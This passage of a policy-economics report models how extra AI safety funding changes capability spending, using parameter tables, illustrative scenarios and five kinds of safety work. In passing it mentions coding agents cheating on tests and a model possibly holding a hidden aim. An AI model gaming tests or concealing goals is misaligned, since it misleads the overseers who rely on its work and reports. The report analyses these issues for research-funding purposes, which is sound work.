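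### Grants and investors

A sudden change in grants could help measure both φ, the response of safety output to funding, and crowding out. Suppose a foundation scores applications and funds only those above 70 points. Projects that scored 69 and 71 were probably about equally good, so any later difference between them is mostly the effect of the money. To measure crowding out, researchers could check whether developers cut back in the areas that gained funding.

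Published papers are a poor way to make that check. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found 80 relevant papers from three companies between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorted them into nine areas. The average is about nine papers per area, and a count that small varies by about three through chance. A company could therefore cut its work in one area by a third without the change being noticeable in the count. Companies also keep some research secret.

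Regular figures on how developers use their compute would be much better, although outsiders would have trouble checking them. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, as Gan notes in the paper on allocating compute.

Surveys can reach investors directly, but existing ones mostly ask for opinions. In Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), 56 per cent of about a hundred institutional investors said companies should spend more than 5 per cent of their AI budgets on safety. The share who called safety and security a top concern fell from 62 per cent the previous autumn to 50 per cent in January, then returned to 62 per cent in April. Just Capital links the rise to events such as the announcement of Claude Mythos. But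 if the January sample was also about a hundred, the standard error of the change is about 7 points, so a rise of 12 could easily be chance.

Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* describes a survey closer to actual spending. In November, 52 per cent of 169 fund managers expected at least one of the largest AI spenders to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Mint gives doubts about financial returns as the reason and does not mention safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held roundtables with 62 institutional investors for *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026). Most participants came from teams that oversee companies their institutions already own, and these teams may have little say over how much new money goes into AI.

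A more useful survey would ask all the managers how much they would invest in the same developer, but tell only half of them that it had passed an independent safety audit. The answers would describe hypothetical investments, and if their standard deviation were half the average, a sample of 169 could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 per cent or more.

### How well we know each parameter

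The labels in the table describe what outsiders or cooperating developers could learn about each parameter with present methods. "Measurable now" means someone could get a useful estimate within a year or two, even if nobody has published one. "Can be bounded" means accounts, logic or comparable cases set limits on the parameter's value.

| Parameter | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K/F | Can be bounded | Accounts limit K, but developers' safety budgets are mostly secret, which leaves a range of about 20 to 300. |
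| φ, from safety funding to output | Guess | Researchers can count papers, but safety output has no agreed unit. |
| Crowding out | Can be bounded | A developer can't save more than the displaced work would have cost it. |
| Risk compensation | Can be bounded | Reassurance can release only the spending that fear was holding back, which is probably a few per cent. |
| Safety output to reliability | Guess | Tests can show what one technique does for one model, but not what 1 per cent more safety research does for all products. |
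| Reliability to revenue | Measurable now | Developers can give a safer model to randomly chosen customers and see what they buy. |
| Revenue to capability spending | Can be bounded | Spending every extra dollar of sales on capability would give an elasticity of about 1 at OpenAI, though investors could push it higher. |
| Technique spillover | Guess | Rare successes like RLHF decide the average, and most samples of projects would contain none. |
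| Whether a release condition binds | Measurable now | Companies' announcements and internal dates show whether a finished model had to wait for safeguards. |
| q, from safety output to the chance of a law | Guess | Major AI laws are rare, and nobody can observe what lawmakers would have done without a finding. |
| L, from a law to capability spending | Can be bounded | Laws in other industries have changed regional investment by amounts that suggest rough limits. |
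| ρ, rivals' response | Guess | The multiplier formula needs ρ between −1 and 1, which still allows any multiplier above a half. |

The bounds on L are loose. The EU's cryptocurrency rules raised venture funding and its data protection law seems to have reduced it, but neither was meant to limit what companies could build. A law that capped the size of training runs could have a far larger effect than either.

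Five of the twelve parameters are guesses. Three of these (φ, q and the link from safety output to reliability) are each the first step in their chain. Better data on spending won't be enough to measure these three, because someone must first define what counts as 1 per cent more safety output.

### Three sets of values

The next table combines the parameters into three sets of illustrative values for effects over a few years. In the negative set, safety work mostly produces warnings, which make developers more careful and lawmakers stricter. In the positive set, it mostly produces safeguards and better products, and the law makes investors slightly more confident. The set near zero mixes these effects.

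| | Negative | Near zero | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Risk compensation | −0.004 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Safety output to reliability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reliability to revenue | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Revenue to capability spending | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| *Demand unlocking, the product of these three* | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Technique spillover | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
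| Release conditions | −0.002 | 0 | 0.003 |
| q, in percentage points | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L | −10% | −8% | +2% |
| *Regulation, q × L* | −0.010 | −0.008 | 0.002 |
| **Sum of the six channels** | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.040 |

In all three sets, ρ is 0.2, so the race multiplier is 1.25. K/F is 100 and φ is 0.5, as in the earlier examples. The elasticities and dollar responses are then:

| | Negative | Near zero | Positive |
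|---|---|---|---|
| ε | −0.016 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| m, dollars of capability spending per extra safety dollar | −$0.81 | $0.06 | $2.50 |

An extra dollar of safety funding therefore lowers capability spending by 81 cents, barely changes it, or raises it by $2.50, depending on which of the three parameter sets is used. The increase is larger than the decrease mainly because demand unlocking can be quite strong and has the same sign as most of the other channels. Spending falls only if warnings and regulation outweigh crowding out and sales, which both raise capability spending in all three sets.

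All of these effects would be too small to see in the totals. In the positive set, 10 per cent more safety funding raises K by 0.25 per cent, which would take about 28,000 years to detect with the method described at the start.

### Which parameter matters most?

Changing one parameter at a time shows which ones it would help to know better. The ranges below are judgments about how far each parameter could reasonably be from its value in the tables.

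| Parameter changed | Range | m, starting near zero | m, starting from the positive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| K/F | 20 to 300 | $0.01 to $0.19 | $0.50 to $7.50 |
| φ | 0.3 to 1 | $0.04 to $0.13 | $1.50 to $5.00 |
| ρ | −0.5 to 0.7 | $0.03 to $0.17 | $1.33 to $6.67 |
| Reliability to revenue | 0.02 to 0.5 | −$0.14 to $1.06 | $1.60 to $4.00 |
| Risk compensation | −0.01 to 0.03 | −$0.69 to $1.81 | $1.25 to $3.75 |
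| L | −20% to +8% | −$0.69 to $1.06 | $1.13 to $2.88 |

In the positive set, K/F affects the answer most, followed by ρ. K/F is also much easier to measure. If the five largest developers published their safety research spending under a common definition, much of the fifteenfold range would disappear without any experiment, but no comparable disclosure would reveal ρ.

L and risk compensation can change the sign of the total, but K/F, φ and ρ can't because they only multiply it. In the set of values that gives a total near zero, a law that cut capability spending by 20 per cent instead of 8 would change the total to a loss of 69 cents. Alarming safety findings could also make the total negative by making developers hold back. A weak link between reliability and revenue is just enough to make it negative.

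The positive set is harder to overturn. With q at 0.1, the law would have to cut K by more than 38 per cent to make the total negative. If safety research had more influence on lawmakers, a smaller cut would be enough, about 13 per cent with q at 0.3. But a q of 0.3 means that doubling safety output makes the law roughly 20 percentage points more likely, which is a lot to expect from research.

### Five kinds of safety work

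Donors fund particular kinds of safety work rather than the average, so the table below divides the set near zero among five kinds that each receive a fifth of the funding. Each entry is the capability spending that one more dollar for that kind of work adds through one channel, before rivals react. The last column includes their reaction. The values are again illustrative, and they average the same 6 cents as before.

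| Kind of work | Crowding out | Risk compensation | Sales and spillover | Release conditions | Regulation | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product alignment | $0.25 | $0.05 | $1.00 | 0 | 0 | $1.63 |
| Misuse safeguards | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.20 | $1.81 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | $0.05 | −$0.50 | 0 | −$0.30 | −$2.00 | −$3.44 |
| Interpretability | $0.05 | $0.35 | $0.05 | 0 | −$0.20 | $0.31 |
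| Theory for future systems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Product alignment, such as stopping coding agents from cheating on tests, raises spending mostly through sales. Song and colleagues found that companies lost more value after failures of accuracy than after failures of safety, privacy or fairness, which supports assuming that this work has the largest effect on sales. If a developer was about to do the same research itself, the extra sales would have come anyway, and the grant only frees the money the developer would have spent. If 53 cents of each dollar freed goes to capability, as in the earlier example of crowding out, m falls to about $0.66.

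For misuse safeguards, the answer depends on whether anything was being held back until they improved. Anthropic is currently holding back general releases, which makes better filters unusually valuable to it. If no release condition were binding and developers weren't holding back out of fear, the entries for those two effects would be zero and m would be $0.69.

Dangerous-capability tests are the hardest to classify. They can stop a release or frighten a developer, and in the table they account for all of the pressure towards a costly law except a small part from interpretability. But if the resulting law reassured investors, and they raised K by 8 per cent instead of cutting it by 8 per cent, the regulation entry would become +$2.00 and m would rise from −$3.44 to +$1.56. The evidence on cryptocurrency rules and on share prices around AI policy news makes this a serious possibility.

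Interpretability work could raise or lower capability spending, because nobody knows what it will find. A method that showed a model to be honest would encourage a developer to give it more freedom and perhaps to build a larger one. If the same method revealed a hidden aim, the developer might pause. Reversing the risk compensation entry changes m from $0.31 to −$0.56.

Theory for future systems gets a zero because its effects would probably come after the few years the table covers. It also displaces little company research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* lists safety by design, which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways, among the areas where companies had published few or no papers and had little incentive to start. The zero could be badly wrong over twenty years if the theory made very powerful systems safe enough to sell.

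A single elasticity for all of this work depends on how donors divide their money. If tests fell from 20 to 10 per cent of safety funding and safeguards rose from 20 to 30 per cent, the average m would go from $0.06 to about $0.59, even though no developer, customer or lawmaker had changed their behavior. Even an exact average would be wrong for every kind of work except theory, and would be off by $3.50 per dollar for tests.

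The kinds of safety work also affect one another. If Amazon's researchers had not found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic would have had much less reason to build a better filter. Without the filter, the discovery might have kept the model off the market for months. The tables leave out these interactions because they add up each effect separately.

How spending responds also depends on who pays for the safety work. In Tsoy's model, audits and fines lead companies to invest more in safety but reduce the profits from using AI, which might slow its adoption. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but the regulator has to fund them. An estimate of how spending responds to safety work that companies did under threat of a fine would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a grant.

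Where a developer gets the compute for safety work matters in a similar way. If a lab takes chips from capability research, K falls by the cost of those chips. If it takes them from serving customers, K need not change. In one of Gan's scenarios, a lab that used customer-serving compute for extra safety research, and did more of that research early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without changing when any new capability arrived.
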